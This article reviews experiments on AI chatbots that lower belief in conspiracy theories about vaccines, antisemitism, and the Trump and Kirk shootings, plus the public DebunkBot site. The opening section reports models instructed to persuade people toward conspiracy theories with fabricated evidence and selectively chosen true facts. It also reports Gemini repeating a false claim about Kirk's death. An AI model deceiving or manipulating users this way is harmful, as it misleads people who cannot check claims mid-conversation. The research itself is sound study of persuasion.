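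One participant was unsure whether the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, and rated the idea at 49. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for it, the participant rated it at 99. In the first experiment, participants also rated the bunking arguments as stronger than the debunking ones, and said they had learned more new information from them. People can hardly check facts in the middle of a conversation, and they seem to be persuaded by claims that look like relevant evidence, whether or not the claims are true.

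In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by just 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. Debunking lost little of its effect because it had hardly relied on falsehoods. Even when ordinary GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, only 4.5% of its claims against the theories were false, compared with 22.8% of its claims for them.

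Some of the drop in bunking came from the about 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was still 64% as large as without the instruction. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

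The fourth experiment compared four models that were then among the most advanced. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16–23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was told to persuade.

Debunking had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of the bunking group. The effect of bunking was also reversible. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99 on chemtrails finished at 10. This is encouraging, but participants were corrected within minutes and told about the deception, and people misled by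 a chatbot in everyday life are unlikely to get either.

### What the results imply for needs-based theories

The eight-version experiment is evidence against the strong needs view, which implies that facts should be virtually useless. The model that acknowledged people's feelings but gave no evidence was the least effective, and the model that gave only information was as effective as any other.

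The dialogues also reduced belief among people with more at stake. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, participants reported how many of their friends and family agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than a control conversation. Among people who called the theory very or extremely important to them, the effect was 9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for everyone else. That difference was not significant, although a needs theorist would expect a smaller effect in this group.

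People who had already heard many counterarguments did not change less than others, which is a problem for the opposite view, that believers simply lack information. If that view were right, they should have changed less, because there was less left to tell them. Perhaps the arguments they had heard were poor, but then people who called those arguments weak should have been easier to persuade, and they were harder. Some of them may have judged bad arguments correctly, and others may have habitually dismissed whatever they heard.

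These results are compatible with the idea that psychological needs help people acquire conspiracy theories in the first place. A need for control or certainty could draw someone to a theory they later give up because of evidence. The experiments all began with people who already held or partly held a theory, and none tried to change the underlying needs.

Psychological needs may also explain why some people kept their beliefs. After the full dialogue with GPT-5.2, 77% of those who had started above the midpoint were still at or above it. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, people who had not lowered their ratings often complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence. It isn't possible to determine from the experiments whether this criticism was fair or a result of motivated reasoning, which can take the form of always asking for more proof.

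If a conspiracy theory mainly serves a need, though, one would expect people who lose it to look for a replacement. The original experiment gives little sign of this. Belief in the other theories on the list also fell slightly and was still below its starting level two months later.

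## Tests on other beliefs, new events and volunteer users

Most of the participants in these experiments were Americans who take surveys for money, so the results may not extend to other people. Ballot and colleagues doubt that participants in the 2024 experiments discussed theories that mattered much to their own lives. About 15% of the theories were about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the most common topic, and only about 8% were about health. Meyer and colleagues warn that people who agree with a conspiracy theory in a survey may not be heavily invested in it or act on it. Nautilus cites Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, on "functional" beliefs, which tie people to a community. Someone could lose more by giving up a belief like that than by changing their mind about Kennedy.

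Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged that they had not tested people who join conspiracy groups. Later researchers mostly recruited from similar online panels, so there is still no direct evidence about members of these groups. There is better evidence about belief in theories tied to people's identity or health.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, which makes them a harder test than theories about the moon landings. In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 2,432 American adults, split roughly evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Half of them believed at least one of six antisemitic theories. The most popular was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. There were 267 believers in the least popular, that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable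 or exaggerated. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study.

The 1,224 believers described in their own words the theory they had rated highest and their evidence for it. One group then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts rather than scolding. A control group talked with the same model about working from home. A third group had the control conversation and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

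The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation (10.5 to 15.7), or 16% of the starting belief. This is within the range of the two original experiments, and the same pattern appeared for each of the six theories. The effect did not differ significantly by political party, but it was smaller among people who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly and among those who viewed Jews least favourably, who are presumably the most important people for a campaign against antisemitism to reach.

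The researchers also asked participants to rate how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. On average, the dialogue did not significantly change this rating, but most participants had not started out with an unfavourable view. Among the 266 whose initial ratings were below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group (3.5 to 11.2). Rabb and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase, which implies a starting average of about 29, so the typical member of this group still saw Jews unfavourably afterwards. The change is still notable because it came from a conversation about facts, while most attempts to reduce prejudice rely on empathy or personal contact.

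About five weeks later, 896 of the believers answered a follow-up survey. Average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 after the debunking dialogue and had since risen to 70.3, so four-fifths of the fall remained. But the control group's ratings had fallen in the meantime, and the researchers estimate that only 49% of the original effect persisted. The lower figure is fairer because it allows for the decline that would have happened without debunking. In 2024, Costello and colleagues had found almost no loss of effect after two months.

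The evidence for a lasting change in attitudes is weaker. Using the same method, the researchers estimated that 53% of the effect persisted among people who had initially seen Jews unfavourably, but they found no significant difference when they compared the groups directly at the follow-up.

### Vaccines and health

Ballot and colleagues tested their own objection in their experiment on COVID-19 theories. The effect with the AI label was 7.9 points, smaller than in 2024, as they had expected for a topic closer to people's lives. Twelve percent of the AI-label group ended below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. But the effect was nearly twice as large with the human label, so evidence seems able to weaken belief even in a personally relevant theory.

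Another team studied vaccine scepticism in general, not only conspiracy theories. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, Hornsey, Smith and colleagues (2025) had 743 sceptics either talk with ChatGPT for three rounds or read a myth-busting fact sheet. The conversation lowered confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet lowered each by less than 1.9%. Both reduced agreement with specific pieces of misinformation by more than 6%, but neither changed people's broader scepticism about vaccines. ChatGPT had little effect on people who mistrusted institutions, and its effect on refusal intentions had diminished a month later.

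A trial at the University of Pennsylvania was less favourable to chatbots. Scheffler, in *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, reports that a chatbot made hesitant parents more likely to say they would vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, but no more so than standard written materials did. One of the researchers said, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The trial measured vaccination intentions rather than belief in a conspiracy, so it doesn't contradict the results above.

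### Events still unfolding

GPT-4 Turbo could draw on decades of published rebuttals when it argued about the moon landings or Kennedy's assassination, but there may be little evidence yet against a theory about a recent event. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard claims that it was staged, and 11% believed them. Almost nothing was publicly known then about the gunman's motives.

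Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment 3–11 days after this attempt on Trump's life and another 6–8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed data from 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial views of the event. Half had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first experiment or Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second. A quarter debated with the model about cats and dogs. The remaining quarter read a fact sheet listing 15 checked facts about the event, with references to news organisations.

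Both events happened after the models' training ended, so the researchers put facts from news reports into the prompts. They marked which facts were confirmed, which rumours had been debunked and which questions remained open. In the Kirk experiment, Gemini could also search the web, but in 34 conversations it still produced the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results.

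The table shows the average change in ratings after the debunking dialogue relative to each comparison group, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| | Trump, against unrelated chat | Trump, against fact sheet | Kirk, against unrelated chat | Kirk, against fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2 (not significant) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
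| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) | +5.1 | +2.2 (not significant) |

These effects are around half as large as those in the original experiments. One reason may be that there was less evidence to present. Another is that belief had less room to fall, because the samples included people whose answers GPT-4o had classified as only "maybe" conspiratorial, and participants did not have to rate their belief above the midpoint. Political party made no reliable difference in either experiment, although both events were intensely partisan.

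The fact sheet also helps show whether good but generic evidence would work as well as the dialogues, which the experiments on why the dialogues work had left open. It lowered belief in people's own theories by only about 1 point relative to the unrelated chat. But the fact sheet listed facts without arguing against any particular theory, and it was probably quicker to read than a conversation lasting about seven minutes. Tailoring alone may therefore not explain the dialogues' larger effect.

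More people dropped out of the debunking dialogues than out of the other groups. In the Trump experiment, 32 participants quit after starting a debunking dialogue, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none in the fact sheet group. The researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their views. They also calculated how much the dropouts could have distorted the results. In the worst case, the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet might have been zero in the Trump experiment, but all the significant results in the Kirk experiment remained significant.

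The researchers used GPT-4o to label the persuasive strategies in every sentence Gemini wrote, to find out how it had argued with so little information. GPT-4o's labels agreed reasonably well with human raters' labels on a sample of 300 sentences. In the Trump dialogues, the share of sentences using facts or reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in GPT-4's earlier dialogues about classic conspiracy theories. The shares were higher for sentences that urged caution while so little was known (by 7.2 points), recommended credible sources (6.2) or contained open questions (5.2), such as what evidence would support the participant's suspicions. In the Kirk dialogues, when more was known about the killer, Gemini's strategies resembled those used against classic theories, with somewhat more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do.

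This coding describes what the model wrote, but it can't show which strategies changed people's minds, because the researchers did not vary them at random. The change in strategy may also have had causes other than the scarcity of facts. The classic dialogues used a different model, and the hurriedly written Trump prompt contained invented commands, such as "EpistemicToothbrush", whose effect nobody measured.

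### Carry-over to later events

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the police arrested a gunman who had been hiding on Trump's property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original participants with conspiratorial views about this second event. Compared with the other two groups combined, people given a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it, and about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The researchers had not preregistered this study.

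The researchers did preregister the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, and its main result was null. After a shooting and arson attack at a Mormon church in Michigan, 872 of the participants rated how strongly they believed that a conspiracy was behind it. Those who had discussed Kirk's death with the AI scored 0.5 points lower than the rest, with a confidence interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. They also scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that small groups secretly control world events. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

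In a second preregistered analysis, people whose belief had fallen more during the Kirk experiment also tended to believe less in a plot behind the church attack, with about 12% of the earlier change still visible. This correlation does not establish that the dialogue caused the later scepticism. The direct comparison between randomised groups is the better test, and it showed no benefit.

Carry-over may depend on how similar the events are. The second attempt on Trump had the same target as the first, while the attack on the church had no obvious connection to Kirk. With one positive and one null result, this is only a guess. The follow-ups also don't show how long belief in the original Trump and Kirk theories stayed lower, because the researchers asked about other events instead.

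### Honest answers and real behaviour

All of these results rely on self-reported beliefs, and participants may want to please the researchers. The antisemitism experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could affect the results. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the control group, but by only 9.3 relative to the group who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The warning alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points. Some of that drop could be politeness and some a real response to the AI's verdict, but even if all of it were politeness, most of the dialogue's effect would remain.

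Even if people answered sincerely, they might not act differently. After the Kirk experiment, support for political violence was the same in the dialogue group as in the group that talked about pets. It was already very low, at about 12 out of 100, so there was little for the dialogue to reduce. The vaccine researchers measured what people said they intended to do. The 2024 study tried to observe a real action with a petition, but the attempt failed. So there is still no good evidence that debunking dialogues change what believers do.

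### Other models and other teams

The 2024 results came from a single proprietary model, GPT-4 Turbo, and Rabb and colleagues wanted to know whether the results depended on that model. Their success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests the results did not, as do the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini. All of these models are also proprietary, so the experiments can't show whether a weaker model that anyone can download and run would be as persuasive.

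Members of the original team also ran most of the successful follow-up experiments. Brendan Nyhan's two experiments at Dartmouth were independent of the team, which is encouraging, but Retraction Watch gives no sample sizes or effect sizes to compare.

Ballot and colleagues, who work at universities in the Netherlands and Germany, provide the clearest published replication by another team. They preregistered their experiment and compared the dialogue with a control conversation, as Costello and colleagues had. They recruited participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, both English-speaking countries, but analysed the two groups together and only invited people who had already used chatbots. The evidence from outside the United States therefore remains thin.

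### Who chooses to talk to a debunking bot?

Study participants talk to the AI because they are paid to. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge, since a chatbot can only correct people who are willing to talk to it. They also worry that believers might see a debunking bot as part of the conspiracy.

When the 2024 paper came out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand opened a public version of the bot at debunkbot.com. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from visitors up to January 2025. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of the theory they had entered, 17% were more certain and 23% were as certain as before. Random fluctuation alone would raise roughly as many ratings as it lowered, so the imbalance is a sign that the bot persuaded some visitors.

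This is weak evidence, however, because there was no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 61% would have lowered their rating anyway. People who start at 100 also can't go any higher. The most common pattern, in 9% of cases, was to answer 100 both before and after. Another 6% answered 0 both times, which means they had never believed the theory. Dollman suspected that many of these extreme answers came from trolls, but had not yet separated them from the sincere visitors. The site may have encouraged trolling by inviting people to test their beliefs against an AI and asking, "Will you change your mind?"

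Among visitors who wrote at least a short description, the AI classified 44% as not having described a conspiracy theory. Two-thirds of these visitors continued with the conspiracy conversation anyway.

The visitors were also unusual. About 68% of those who gave their politics leaned Democratic, and only 11.5% leaned Republican. More of them had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. They had probably come out of curiosity after reading about the study. The site had over 30,000 visitors, but most left without finishing a conversation, and 34% of respondents withheld their data. Dollman points out that researchers would most like to study the people suspicious enough to withhold their data.

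So the website does not resolve the doubt about engagement. Rabb and colleagues suggest building debunking bots into search engines and social media, advertising them, or having people whom believers trust recommend them. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) reports the encouraging finding that people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to bots that gave balanced viewpoints. But DebunkBot is prompted to argue for one side, and its name makes this obvious before the conversation starts.
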